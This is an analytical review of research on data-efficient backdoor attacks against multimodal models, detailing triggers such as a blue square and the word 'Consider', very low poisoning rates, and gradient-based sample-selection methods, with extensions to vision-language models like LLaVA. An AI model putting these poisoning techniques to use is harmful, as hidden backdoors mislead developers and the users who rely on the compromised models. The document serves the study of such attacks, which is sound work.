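# Data-efficient backdoor attacks on multimodal models: choosing which samples and modalities to poison

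## Backdoors in models that combine several kinds of input

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine learning model so that it works normally on ordinary inputs but produces an output chosen by the attacker whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning. They add the trigger to a few training samples and change the labels of those samples to the desired output. A model trained on that data learns both its task and the link between the trigger and the attacker's target.

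Most research on backdoors has dealt with models, such as image classifiers, that take one kind of input, or modality. Many systems take several. A program that answers questions about pictures needs both the picture and the question, and a speech recogniser makes fewer errors in a noisy room if it also has video of the speaker's lips. Each modality gives an attacker another place to put a trigger. Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Multimodal Learning*, asked which training samples an attacker would need to alter, in which modalities, and how few would be enough.

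The paper's main example is visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a written question about an image. To poison a sample, the attacker puts a blue square of 64 by 64 pixels in the middle of the image, adds the word "Consider" to the start of the question, and replaces the correct answer with "wallet". If the attack works, the trained network answers "wallet" to questions that carry the trigger, whatever the image shows. An attacker can also poison only the image or only the question, and this choice can affect whether the attack works. In the paper's opening illustration, adding only the word changes the answer from "woman" to "wallet", but adding both the word and the blue square leaves the correct answer unchanged.

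The attack success rate (ASR) of a backdoor attack is the share of triggered test inputs on which the backdoor activates. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned samples divided by the size of the training set. A sample counts once, even if the attacker alters several of its modalities. The poisoning rates here are very small. The lowest one in the paper's abstract is 0.005%, or 22 samples out of about 443,000.

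Formally, Han and colleagues describe the victim's training as the search for parameters θ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{|\tilde D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\tilde D}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\;+\;\frac{1}{|\hat D|}\sum_{(\hat x,\hat y)\in\hat D}\ell(f_\theta(\hat x),\hat y),$$

where f is the model, ℓ the loss, D̃ the clean samples and D̂ the poisoned ones. Read literally, this gives 22 poisoned samples as much total weight as all the clean ones. The VQA experiments were less generous to the attacker: the poisoned samples simply went in with the rest for a regular training run.

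In Han and colleagues' definition of ASR for VQA, a triggered sample counts as a success only if the model's output matches none of the human annotators' answers. That cannot be the whole criterion, because any wrong answer would then count. Their clean network scores about 61% on the task, so it gives many wrong answers without a backdoor, yet they report an ASR of exactly 0% for image-only triggers in nearly every test. They say they took the metric from an earlier attack on VQA, but its definition is slightly different. *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (Walmer, Sikka and colleagues, 2021) defines ASR as the fraction of triggered samples that activate the backdoor, excluding any sample for which the *target* is among the ten annotators' answers. The exclusion stops a correct answer of "wallet", the target, from counting as a successful attack. It hardly ever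 applies, since a model that answered "wallet" to every question would score 0.00182% on the task. The ASR figures for VQA are therefore almost certainly the share of triggered questions that the network answered with "wallet".

### Victim models and training data

Han and colleagues attacked three kinds of system. The second, audio-video speech recognition (AVSR), transcribes speech from sound and lip movements together.

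| Task | Victim networks | Training samples | Triggers | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | BUTD, MFB, BAN 4, MCAN, MMNasNet | about 443,000 (VQAv2) | blue square in the image; "Consider" before the question | the answer "wallet" |
| AVSR | TM-CTC | 45,839 (LRS2) | small white square in a corner of the lip region; a spoken "Hi, Siri" over the first second | "Consider" at the start of the transcript |
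| Tweet classification | a two-branch convolutional network | 9,601 (CrisisMMD) | blue square in the image; "Consider" before the text | the label "not-informative" |

All five VQA systems work in two stages. A ready-made object detector picks out 36 regions of the image and turns each into a list of numbers. The VQA network then combines these lists with the question and chooses among 2,991 possible answers. The network has no other access to the image, so an image trigger that the detector misses or distorts may never reach the part of the system that learns the backdoor.

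The training set has 443,757 questions, according to the VQA project's download page. The project lists 214,354 validation questions, but Han and colleagues give about 44,000, so they may have measured ASR on a subset.

The speech model comes from *Deep Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (Afouras, Chung and colleagues, 2018). One encoder processes the sound and another processes a video crop of the mouth. Further layers combine the two sets of features and output character probabilities for every video frame. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) aligns these frame-by-frame predictions with the written sentence. The LRS2 dataset contains sentences from BBC television, each at most 100 characters or ten seconds long. An attack on this model succeeds if the target word appears in the transcript. Han and colleagues report a test set of roughly 1,082 sentences, but *LRS3-TED* (2018), which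 describes a sister dataset, gives 1,243 for the LRS2 test set and about 47,000 for the training and validation sets together. The attack success rates for speech probably come from the validation set, since the 45,839 training sentences and these 1,082 add up to almost exactly 47,000.

In the third task, the victim is a classifier that sorts tweets and their images by whether they are informative about a natural disaster (Ofli, Alam and Imran, 2020, *Analysis of Social Media Data using Multimodal Deep Learning for Disaster Response*). The attack makes the classifier label informative tweets as "not-informative". Because there are only two labels, any ordinary mistake on an informative tweet counts as a successful attack, so the attack success rate (ASR) starts somewhat above zero even for a clean model.

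Han and colleagues tested small networks, each built for one task. They did not test general vision-language models, which can hold open-ended conversations about images. Walmer and colleagues used the same families of VQA network and list them at 23 million to 210 million parameters, depending on the family and version, plus at least 75 million for the detector. The instruction-following models attacked in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks* (2025) include language models of 1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and even those are modest in size.

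### What the attacker controls

The attacker in this work is a malicious data supplier who can alter samples and their labels, but someone else trains the model. Han and colleagues vary the attacker's position in two ways.

The attacker may supply all or part of the training data. Under "full delegation", a single supplier provides the whole training set and can poison any sample in it. Under "partial delegation", a company merges data from several suppliers, one of them malicious. In the experiments, the malicious supplier holds a random 20% of the data, or about 89,000 VQA samples and 9,200 speech samples. This random split probably favors the attacker, because a real supplier's data could differ systematically from everyone else's.

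Attackers also differ in what they know about the victim. To decide which samples to poison, the attacker trains a surrogate model, a stand-in for the one the victim will train later. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the victim's architecture and training settings and can copy them. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows only the task and has to guess the rest.

The attacker also wants the finished model to perform normally. The attacks barely changed ordinary performance, so a victim who checked only that would notice nothing. A clean BUTD network scored 61.21% on VQA, while networks poisoned at a rate of 1% (about 4,400 samples) scored 61.46% and 60.93% under the paper's two forms of attack. At a poisoning rate of 0.5% (about 230 samples), the speech model's word error rate rose from 33.02% to 33.54% and 33.34% under the two attacks.

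### The dual-key attack

Walmer and colleagues describe their work as the first study of backdoors in multimodal models. Their threat model differs in that the attacker trains the network and hands over the finished model. They wanted a backdoor that activates only when one trigger is in the image and another is in the question. They required both for stealth, since a user is much less likely to stumble on both at once.

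Poisoning both modalities was not enough to make the backdoor require both triggers. When every poisoned sample carried both, ASR reached 100% with a plain coloured patch, but the question trigger alone also worked 100% of the time. The network had learned the word and ignored the patch. Walmer and colleagues therefore split the poisoned samples into three equal parts. One part carried both triggers and the false answer. The other two carried a single trigger each and kept the correct answer, which taught the network not to respond to one trigger alone.

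Even then, a plain patch was a weak trigger. With the best plain patch, a magenta one, ASR was 78.5% and the question trigger alone still activated the backdoor on 22.7% of questions. Patches optimised so that the object detector would reliably register them worked much better. With the best of these, optimised to register as purple flowers, ASR rose to 98.3% and the question trigger alone worked only 1.1% of the time.

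These results come from a poisoning rate of 1%, or about 4,400 samples chosen at random, of which only a third carried the false answer. Han and colleagues say that the dual-key attack needs this 1%, and compare it with 0.006% (about 27 samples) for their own attack. The gap is smaller than this comparison suggests, because the optimised patch still gave an ASR of 91.1% at a rate of 0.1%, or about 440 samples. The dual-key network also had more to learn, because its backdoor had to stay inactive when only one trigger was present, a condition that Han and colleagues do not impose.

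Other researchers had studied multimodal poisoning in the meantime. Han and colleagues list *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2023) among the works that poison only images, but its abstract presents it as a departure from image-only poisoning. The earlier multimodal attacks in Han and colleagues' comparison all selected samples at random, which treats every sample as equally useful to the attacker.

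### Forgetting scores, and why they fail here

For image classifiers, there was already evidence that samples are not equally useful. Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, borrowed an idea from research on ordinary training. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, had defined a forgetting event as a moment when a network that classified an example correctly gets it wrong after the next update. For a poisoned sample, "correctly" means that the network outputs the attacker's target. The forgetting score counts these events over a training run. Wu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, write it as

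$$F(x',t)=\sum_{i=1}^{M-1}\mathbb{1}\left[f(x';\theta_i)=t\ \text{and}\ f(x';\theta_{i+1})\neq t\right],$$

where x′ is the poisoned input, t the target, θ_i the parameters at epoch i, and M the number of epochs.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, Xia and colleagues found that the network never forgot 66.1% of the poisoned samples, forgot 17.0% once, and forgot 16.9% at least twice. They then removed poisoned samples, starting with the least forgotten. Removing the first 40% made almost no difference to ASR. Past 60%, the removals began to reach samples that the network had forgotten at least once, and ASR fell quickly, which showed that the attack depended mostly on those samples.

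An attacker cannot just poison everything and keep the samples with the highest scores. When Xia and colleagues added more poisoned samples, the network learned the trigger so easily that the number of samples forgotten more than once barely grew. They therefore searched in rounds. They trained a model on a small poisoned pool, discarded the half with the fewest forgetting events, refilled the pool at random, and repeated this ten times. On CIFAR-10, the selected samples matched the ASR of random selection with 47% to 75% as many samples. The comparison was fairly strict, since it set the best of three searches against the best of thirty random draws to equalise computing time.

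Han and colleagues tried the forgetting score on visual question answering (VQA) and audio-visual speech recognition (AVSR), and it did no better than random selection. With about 27 poisoned VQA samples, the attack success rate was 87.7% for the forgetting score and 88.2% for random selection. With 23 poisoned AVSR samples, the rates were 87.0% and 88.2%.

On VQA, 99.2% of the poisoned samples had at most one forgetting event, compared with 83.1% on CIFAR-10. VQA therefore had almost none of the repeatedly forgotten samples that made the score useful. Han and colleagues attribute this to the large number of possible answers and the short training run (30 epochs for BUTD), which leaves few chances to learn a sample, forget it and learn it again.

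The forgetting score fails on the speech model for a different reason. The model outputs a sentence, and the score counts a prediction as correct only if the whole sentence is exactly right, which seldom happens at a word error rate of 33%. A sample that the model never gets right can never be forgotten, so nearly every score is zero. On CIFAR-10 a zero usually marks an easy sample, but here it gives no information about the sample. A looser definition of a correct prediction might have helped. Han and colleagues already count an attack on this model as successful when the target word appears in the transcript. They could have counted forgetting events the same way, but they report no such test.

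Even if the score worked, the search would be slow, because each round needs a full training run. Han and colleagues estimate that 30 rounds on the speech model would take almost 22 days. Wu and colleagues, from the same group, had already cut the CIFAR-10 search from 300 training epochs to 60 by scoring each sample early in training, based on how far the model's prediction was from the target class. They tested that score only on image and 3D-shape classifiers. For multimodal models, the group used gradients instead, which do not depend on whether an answer is exactly right.

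## What each modality contributes to the backdoor

Before scoring individual samples, Han and colleagues measured how well a backdoor works through each modality. They chose samples to poison at random and put a trigger in one modality or both. Except where noted, they tested each model with the same triggers used to train it.

### Questions and images

On VQA, the trigger word in the question accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. The table gives ASR in per cent when only one modality carried a trigger.

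| Network | Question, 0.01% (44 samples) | Question, 0.1% (444 samples) | Question, 1% (about 4,400) | Image, 1% (about 4,400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 99.88 | 99.99 | 100 | 49.74 |
| MFB | 0 | 99.68 | 100 | 0 |
| BAN 4 | 0 | 99.74 | 100 | 0 |
| MCAN | 80.24 | 99.99 | 100 | 0 |
| MMNasNet | 98.76 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The number of poisoned samples needed varies widely between networks. The word had no effect on MFB and BAN 4 after 44 poisoned samples, but almost always worked after 444. With enough samples, the word worked every time on all five networks, while the blue square worked on only one, and only about half the time. Han and colleagues note that the question also matters more than the image in ordinary VQA.

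Adding the square to the word helped a little. With 27 poisoned samples (0.006%), BUTD reached 88.19% with both triggers and 83.11% with the word alone, a gain of about five points. The gain was 3.3 points on MCAN and 0.5 on MMNasNet. Han and colleagues use the term complementarity for this advantage of poisoning two modalities over poisoning one. However, the BUTD model trained on both triggers reached 87.07% when they tested it with the word alone, so the square added about one point at test time. The other four or so came from training with both triggers or from chance.

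### Sound and lip movements

On AVSR, the backdoor worked better through video, although the task relies mainly on sound. Afouras and colleagues measured word error rates of 10.1% from sound alone, 54.7% from video alone and 8.2% from both. Because sound dominated, they added background chatter to about a quarter of the training samples to keep the model from neglecting the video. With 23 poisoned samples (0.05%), Han and colleagues achieved an attack success rate of 88.17% with the white square in the video and 57.85% with the spoken "Hi, Siri".

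Han and colleagues do not explain the reversal. One plausible reason is that the square looks the same in every frame of every clip, while the spoken phrase mixes with whatever the speaker is saying. Noise may also have contributed. The clean model's word error rate of 33.02% is close to the 33.5% that Afouras and colleagues report for noisy sound without a separate language model, and far above their 13.7% for clean sound. If Han and colleagues used noisy sound, the noise would have obscured the audio trigger as well as the speech.

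Video's lead also disappeared as the number of poisoned samples grew. With 46 poisoned samples (0.1%), the two triggers were level at about 94.6%, and with 92 (0.2%), audio was a point ahead. The model needed fewer samples to learn the video trigger, but once learned, that trigger was no stronger than the audio one.

### Turning success rates into weights

Han and colleagues summarise these results as a weight for each modality:

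$$w_i=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_r(B_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{ASR}_r(B_k)},$$

where B_i is a backdoor that uses modality i alone, r is the poisoning rate and K is the number of modalities. For the speech model at 0.05%, video gets 88.17 / (88.17 + 57.85), or about 0.6, and audio gets 0.4. On VQA the image trigger has an ASR of zero at low poisoning rates, so the weights are about 1 for the question and 0 for the image. The weights later go into the score that ranks samples.

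The weights depend heavily on the poisoning rate r. On BUTD, the image's weight rises from 0 at the lowest rates to 0.33 at 1%, although the formula gives video a weight of 0.50 at 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5%. Han and colleagues recommend using trial and error to find a rate at which the modalities differ significantly. This helps to tell the modalities apart, but the resulting weights describe them where the contrast is greatest.

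### The modality or the trigger?

A modality's weight also depends on the trigger used. Han and colleagues tested this on the speech model by changing the size of the white square. Video's weight was 0.52 with a single white pixel, and 0.60 with squares of 5 by 5 and 20 by 20 pixels. They used the same spoken phrase throughout, so it is unknown whether a different sound would have given audio more weight than video.

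They left VQA out of this test because the question dominates so heavily there. But Walmer and colleagues had already found that the choice of image trigger matters a great deal on VQA. They poisoned only the images of about 4,400 samples (1%) and trained a version of BUTD on them. A plain magenta patch gave an ASR of 61.21%, and a patch optimised for the object detector gave 97.28%. Their question trigger had an ASR of 100%, so the image's weight under the formula would be 0.38 with the first patch and 0.49 with the second.

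Walmer and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with the four zeros in the table. Their plain patches had an average ASR of 58.58% across ten VQA networks and four detectors. Seven of those networks belong to the families on which Han and colleagues report 0%. If all seven had scored 0%, the average could not have exceeded 30%. Han and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy, which might come from the colour of the patch, the detector or the training. It is therefore safer not to generalise their image weight of zero beyond the one blue square they used.

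Still, a weak trigger cannot be the whole explanation. Walmer and colleagues' optimised patch worked 97.28% of the time as the only trigger. But when every poisoned sample carried both triggers, the optimised patch, like the plain one, had almost no effect on its own. It activated the backdoor in just 0.02% of cases, while the word alone did so in 98.15%.

### When two triggers do worse than one

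Han and colleagues also report competition, in which poisoning two modalities works worse than poisoning one. The table shows ASR in per cent for the speech model and the tweet classifier, again with random selection.

| Task and poisoning rate | Video or image alone | Audio or text alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 0.05% (23 samples) | 88.17 | 57.85 | 91.22 or 88.22 |
| Speech, 0.1% (46) | 94.64 | 94.55 | 93.16 |
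| Speech, 0.2% (92) | 94.36 | 95.38 | 93.90 |
| Speech, 0.5% (229) | 95.84 | 94.18 | 95.84 |
| Tweets, 0.5% (48) | 90.21 | 80.29 | 86.16 |
| Tweets, 1% (96) | 95.32 | 83.22 | 88.05 |
| Tweets, 2% (192) | 97.64 | 86.39 | 91.55 |

The speech results are weak evidence that poisoning both modalities works less well than poisoning one. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, the attack success rate is 1.5 points lower with both modalities poisoned than with video alone. That is a difference of 16 of the roughly 1,082 test clips, and each success rate has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The gap is the same size at 0.2%, but compared with audio alone, and it disappears at 0.5%.

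The case for complementarity on this task is no better. It rests on the lowest poisoning rate, for which the paper gives two ASRs for what appears to be the same experiment. The higher, 91.22%, is three points better than video alone, but the lower, 88.22%, is no improvement. Another of the paper's experiments favours the lower value. In that experiment, the attacker drew 23 samples at random from a random fifth of the data, which is equivalent to drawing them at random from all of it, and the ASR was 87.87%.

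The tweet classifier gives much stronger evidence of competition. At a poisoning rate of 1%, adding the text trigger to the image trigger lowered ASR from 95.32% to 88.05%. The test set has 1,573 tweets, as does the development set in *Analysis of Social Media Data using Multimodal Deep Learning for Disaster Response*, where 1,056 are informative and so open to this attack. On 1,056 tweets, sampling error could explain a gap of one or two points, but not seven. ASR also fell at the other two poisoning rates.

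In each case, the result with both triggers falls between the results with the image trigger alone and the text trigger alone. This may be because a classifier poisoned with both triggers relies partly on the text trigger, which is less dependable. Testing that classifier with one trigger at a time could show whether this is so, but Han and colleagues report no such test.

### A backdoor that needs both triggers

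They did run that test on the speech model. The middle columns below show ASR in per cent for models whose poisoned samples all carried both triggers. The last two columns come from a separate experiment in which each poisoned sample randomly carried the video trigger, the audio trigger or both.

| Poisoning rate | Trained on pairs: video alone | Trained on pairs: audio alone | Trained on a mix: video alone | Trained on a mix: audio alone |
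|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (23 samples) | 73.48 | 0 | 80.07 | 0 |
| 0.1% (46) | 65.90 | 0.28 | 93.44 | 36.69 |
| 0.2% (92) | 20.70 | 2.50 | 94.55 | 88.08 |
| 0.5% (229) | 0.65 | 6.47 | 94.92 | 96.03 |

In the models trained on pairs, the video trigger alone became less effective as the number of poisoned samples grew. Han and colleagues interpret this as suppression: the model largely ignores one modality because the other matters more to the backdoor, and more poisoning strengthens the effect.

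That reading does not fit the bottom row. If the model had come to neglect one modality, the trigger in the other should have worked alone. Neither trigger did, but the two together succeeded 95.84% of the time. The model may instead have learned to require both triggers. Han and colleagues do not test this inference, but the models trained on a mix support it. Their training data paired each trigger alone with the false transcript, and at 0.5% they responded to either one. With enough poisoned samples, the speech model seems to learn whichever combinations its training data contains.

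VQA networks do not require both triggers by default. Walmer and colleagues had to add counterexamples to make theirs do so. When Han and colleagues trained BUTD on a random mix of poisoned samples, the square alone never activated the backdoor, even at a 1% poisoning rate, where roughly 1,500 of the 4,400 poisoned samples would have carried only the square.

### Larger and newer models

Text also dominates in general vision-language models. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) benchmarks backdoor attacks on two of them, the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. Its main experiments used 20,000 clean training samples and about 200 poisoned ones, a rate of roughly 1%. One attack combined a nonsense word in the instruction with a small patch of noise in the image to make the model refuse to answer. On LLaVA, the word alone triggered a refusal every time, while the patch alone never did.

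The image contributed more when the attacker's goal concerned the picture's content. One attack used an optimised patch and the word "Consider" to try to make LLaVA call a car a banana. It succeeded 22.6% of the time with the word alone, 9.7% with the patch alone and 36.4% with both.

Image triggers could also work well alone, depending on their design. For the refusal attack on LLaVA, the small patch scored 0%, but a cartoon picture blended faintly over the whole image scored 97.3%. The same overlay scored 64.3% on Qwen. A faint wave pattern across the whole image also scored 0% on LLaVA, so covering a large area was not enough. With 1,000 poisoned samples (5%), the patch and the wave pattern both reached about 99%.

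The attack's success may also depend on whether the vision encoder, which processes the images, is trained. Most runs in *BackdoorVLM* kept it fixed, much as the VQA networks use a fixed object detector. One attack aimed to make LLaVA respond as if every triggered image were the Mona Lisa. With 1,000 poisoned samples, a patch trigger succeeded 59.5% of the time when the encoder was fixed and 98.4% when the whole model was trainable.

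Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, found an even more lopsided result in InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits an image according to a written instruction. They let v stand for how much closer the output is to the attacker's target image than to the normal output. They then calculated the contribution of the image trigger, φ_I, and the interaction between the two triggers, 𝓘:

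$$\phi_I=\tfrac12\big[v(I)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(I,T)-v(T)\big],$$

$$\mathcal I=v(I,T)-v(I)-v(T)+v(\varnothing).$$

Here I and T are the image and text triggers, and ∅ means neither. The image trigger's contribution is the average of its effect on a clean input and its effect when the text trigger is present. The interaction is positive if the two triggers together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

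In one experiment, Wang and colleagues paired a white box in the image with the word "mignneko" and put both in 5% of the training data, or about 3,200 of the 64,000 examples the model processed. The text trigger contributed 0.953 and the image trigger 0.0045. They call this imbalance backdoor modality collapse. The interaction between the two triggers was negative in all 18 settings they tried, ranging from about −0.006 to −0.22.

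A negative interaction can arise because one trigger is redundant, even if the triggers don't interfere with each other. The most negative value came from a pair with eyeglasses as the image trigger. The published figures imply that the eyeglasses raised v by about 0.22 on a clean input but by almost nothing when the text trigger was present, because the text had already produced the target.

The white box did work as a trigger on its own, with an ASR of 77.6% when Wang and colleagues poisoned only the images. A text trigger alone had an ASR of 99.6%. Han and colleagues' formula would give the image a weight of 0.44 based on those figures, although the image contributed almost nothing when the model trained on both triggers together. A weight calculated from separate attacks can therefore badly overstate what a modality adds to a joint attack.

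The image input is still vulnerable even though text dominates. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Under the Skin* that an image can activate a backdoor planted only through text.

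## How samples are scored and selected, and what selection gains

The gradient of the loss on a training sample measures how a small change to each network parameter would affect the error on that sample. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, so a sample with a large gradient has a large influence on what the network learns next. Han and colleagues use the size of the gradient to estimate how much each poisoned sample would contribute to the backdoor.

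### The backdoor gradient score

The simplest version of the score is the length of the gradient:

$$\chi_t(\hat x,\hat y)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_t(\hat x,\hat y)\rVert_2,$$

where g_t is the gradient at epoch t for the poisoned input x̂ with the attacker's target ŷ. The expectation is over training runs, and in practice Han and colleagues average ten of them.

Length ignores direction, and a large gradient is of little use to the attacker if it moves the network away from the backdoor. The second version therefore compares each gradient with the average direction a of the gradients in the current poisoned set D̂:

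$$a=\mathbb{E}_{\hat D}\left[\frac{g_t(\hat x,\hat y)}{\lVert g_t(\hat x,\hat y)\rVert_2}\right],\qquad \chi_t(\hat x,\hat y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{g_t(\hat x,\hat y)\cdot a}{\lVert a\rVert_2}\right].$$

The new score is the length of the gradient's projection onto *a*, the average backdoor direction. Suppose a network has two parameters, *a* is (1, 0), and two poisoned samples have gradients (3, 4) and (4.8, 1.4). Both gradients have length 5, but their projections have lengths 3 and 4.8, so the second sample ranks higher.

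Projection alone can still favour useless samples. A VQA network has trouble learning that a blue square means "wallet", so samples with only the square keep producing large gradients. Han and colleagues found that these samples could score as highly as samples with the trigger word, which work far better. The final version, the backdoor gradient score (BAGS), multiplies each modality's projection by that modality's weight w:

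$$\mathrm{BAGS}=\sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j\,\frac{g_t(\hat x^{(j)},\hat y)\cdot a}{\lVert a\rVert_2}.$$

The VQA weights are 1 for the question and 0 for the image, so a sample poisoned only in its image scores zero, however large its gradient. It is less clear how the formula scores samples that carry both triggers, because a VQA network needs both an image and a question to produce an answer, and the paper does not explain how to divide the resulting gradient between them.

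### Co-attack and Mix-attack

Co-attack puts a trigger in every modality of each sample it poisons. It searches for samples in rounds, as Xia and colleagues do, but ranks them by BAGS. In each round, the attacker trains a surrogate model on the poisoned data, discards the lowest-scoring poisoned samples and draws random replacements. After ten rounds, the attacker gives the poisoned data to the victim, who trains a new model on it.

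Mix-attack also chooses which modalities to poison. With two modalities, a sample can be poisoned in three ways, with either trigger alone or with both. Only one version of a sample can be in the training set at a time. In each round, the attacker keeps the highest-scoring version of each sample, then discards and replaces samples as in Co-attack.

This search covers very little of the data. In the VQA experiments, each round replaced 40% of the poisoned samples. For a set of 27, ten rounds would score about 125 of some 443,000 candidates. The published algorithm also ends with a replacement step, so about 11 of the final 27 samples would be unscored random draws. Wu and colleagues used nearly the same loop for image classifiers, but their algorithm replaces a smaller share in later rounds, so fewer of the final samples are unscored.

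### Gains on VQA

The table shows ASR in per cent on the BUTD network when both triggers are present in training and testing.

| Poisoned samples | Random selection | Co-attack |
|---|---|---|
| 27 (0.006%) | 88.19 | 94.37 |
| 29 (0.0065%) | 92.62 | 97.39 |
| 31 (0.007%) | 97.92 | 98.62 |
| 44 (0.01%) | 99.78 | 99.34 |

Co-attack beats random selection by about six points with 27 poisoned samples, but success rises so steeply in this range that poisoning a few more randomly chosen samples has the same effect. Co-attack with 29 samples does about as well as random selection with 31. With 44 samples, random selection is slightly ahead.

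Selection therefore explains little of the difference between this attack and the dual-key attack, which poisoned about 4,400 samples (1%). Random selection reaches 99.78% with a hundredth of that number. Han and colleagues' abstract reports an ASR above 96% for 22 samples (0.005%), but no row in the paper's tables matches that result. The smallest VQA set in the tables has 27 samples, and neither attack exceeds 96% until the set has 29 samples.

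Mix-attack appears to gain much more, mainly because its baseline wastes samples. The next table gives ASR for the question trigger alone, with two baselines. In the first, the attacker picks both the samples and their modalities at random. In the second, the attacker picks samples at random but always poisons the question.

| Poisoned samples | Random samples and modalities | Random samples, question only | Mix-attack |
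|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (0.006%) | 60.94 | 83.11 | 90.71 |
| 29 (0.0065%) | 60.28 | 90.27 | 95.50 |
| 31 (0.007%) | 75.57 | 97.49 | 98.62 |
| 44 (0.01%) | 77.64 | 99.88 | 99.66 |

With 27 poisoned samples, Mix-attack is about 30 points ahead of the first baseline. Always poisoning the question accounts for 22 of those points and requires no sample scoring. Sample selection could have added at most the remaining eight, some of which may come from using both triggers in the same sample. Mix-attack put only the question trigger in 77.8% of the samples it selected and both triggers in the rest.

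Image-only samples may weaken the attack as well as take up places in the poisoned set. A random mix of 44 samples should include about 29 with the question trigger, but its ASR is 77.64%, compared with 90.27% for 29 question-only samples. This fits Han and colleagues' view that image-only samples pull training away from the backdoor, although ASR varied a lot between runs with random mixes.

### Gains on speech and tweets

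Selection reduced the number of poisoned samples needed by a larger proportion on the speech model. Co-attack reached 93.25% with 23 samples (0.05%), about the same as random selection with 46 (93.16%). The paper gives two conflicting baselines for 23 samples, and Co-attack beats the lower by five points but the higher by only two.

The advantage shrinks with more samples. With 46 samples (0.1%), Co-attack reached 94.27%, selection by forgetting score 94.36%, and random samples with only the video trigger 94.64%. These differences are only a few test clips.

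Mix-attack mostly helped the audio trigger. With 46 samples, the audio trigger alone activated the backdoor 90.39% of the time, compared with 36.69% when the mix was random. But random selection did better on the video trigger at all four poisoning rates. With 23 samples, for example, it reached 80.07%, compared with 75.14% for Mix-attack. This is surprising because the weights favour video.

On the tweet classifier, choosing the right modality could matter more than choosing the samples. With 96 poisoned tweets (1%), Co-attack raised ASR from 88.05% to 92.76%, while putting the trigger only in the images of 96 random tweets gave 95.32%. The image-only attack led by almost five points with 192 tweets (2%), but Co-attack led with 48 (0.5%). Han and colleagues report no Mix-attack results for this task, so it is unclear whether selecting by score would have resulted in the better option.

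### What scoring costs

BAGS is much faster than the forgetting score because it needs only a few epochs of training in each round. The times below are for ten rounds on six graphics cards.

| Model | Forgetting score | BAGS, early in training | BAGS, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 8.4 hours (30 epochs a round) | 1.2 hours (4 epochs) | under 0.1 hours |
| MCAN | 49.4 hours (40 epochs) | 4.9 hours (4 epochs) | under 0.1 hours |
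| Speech model | 177.4 hours (300 epochs) | 14.8 hours (25 epochs) | under 0.1 hours |

These figures almost certainly leave out the training runs that set the modality weights. On the speech model, the forgetting score took 177.4 hours for 3,000 epochs, or about 3.5 minutes per epoch. At that speed, the 250 epochs of the BAGS search would take 14.8 hours, which accounts for all of the reported time.

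Setting the weights takes one training run for each trigger. The speech model normally trains for 400 epochs, so the two runs would take about 47 hours, three times as long as the search. The total would still be far below 177 hours. Finding a suitable poisoning rate by trial and error would add runs. Co-attack might not need the weights, since all its candidates carry the same triggers.

Scoring samples before any training takes the least computation, but the evidence for it is mixed. With 46 speech samples (0.1%), Co-attack reached an ASR of 93.91% this way, less than one percentage point above random selection. On BUTD, Mix-attack with both triggers reached between 90.68% and 93.98%, depending on how the network's parameters were initialized. But when Han and colleagues scored samples for Co-attack on BUTD after one epoch of training, ASR was only 82.13%, rising to 93.54% after five epochs.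 They do not explain why one epoch gave worse results than none, and they give no poisoning rate for either BUTD test.

Wu and colleagues' earlier score, based on distance from the target label, worked poorly when the scoring model was trained for too long. On CIFAR-10, with about 50 poisoned images (0.1%), it selected worse samples than random selection did after more than 15 epochs, because the model had by then learned most of the influential samples and their scores were low. BAGS, by contrast, was still improving slightly at epoch 20 on BUTD.

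### Less data and unknown networks

An attacker who supplies only a fifth of the data must train the surrogate on that fifth. On VQA, this nearly eliminated Co-attack's advantage at the lowest poisoning rate, where Co-attack scored 85.37% with 27 samples (0.006%) and random selection scored 84.55%. Mix-attack still reached 91.68% on the question trigger, compared with 63.32% for a random mix. This would make sense if most of Mix-attack's benefit comes from avoiding image-only samples, which takes little data to learn.

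The same experiment gives a rough idea of the noise. Random draws from a fifth of the data should do as well as random draws from all of it, yet the baseline fell from 88.19% to 84.55% with 27 samples and by four points with 31 samples (0.007%). Co-attack's six-point gain on the full data is only a little larger than these shifts.

On the speech model, Co-attack kept its advantage, scoring 93.53% against 87.87% for 23 samples. Han and colleagues suggest that the speech data is more uniform than the VQA data, so a fifth of it better represents the whole. But Mix-attack lost most of its success with the audio trigger. The table gives ASR in per cent for audio alone.

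| Poisoned samples | All data: random mix | All data: Mix-attack | A fifth of the data: random mix | A fifth of the data: Mix-attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 (0.05%) | 0 | 35.21 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 46 (0.1%) | 36.69 | 90.39 | 43.16 | 5.64 |
| 92 (0.2%) | 88.08 | 92.42 | 85.49 | 17.56 |
| 229 (0.5%) | 96.03 | 93.25 | 94.82 | 67.28 |

The same number of poisoned samples makes up five times as large a share of the attacker's smaller dataset. Han and colleagues think this led the surrogate to select more video-only samples. For 23 samples, the video trigger improved from 79.48% with a random mix to 88.72% with Mix-attack, but an attacker who wanted either trigger to work would have done better with random selection.

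In the hardest test, the attacker had a fifth of the VQA data and did not know the victim's architecture. Han and colleagues selected samples with BUTD and used them to poison four other networks. The question trigger worked 99.40% of the time on MFB, 93.96% on BAN 4, 90.32% on MMNasNet and 75.60% on MCAN.

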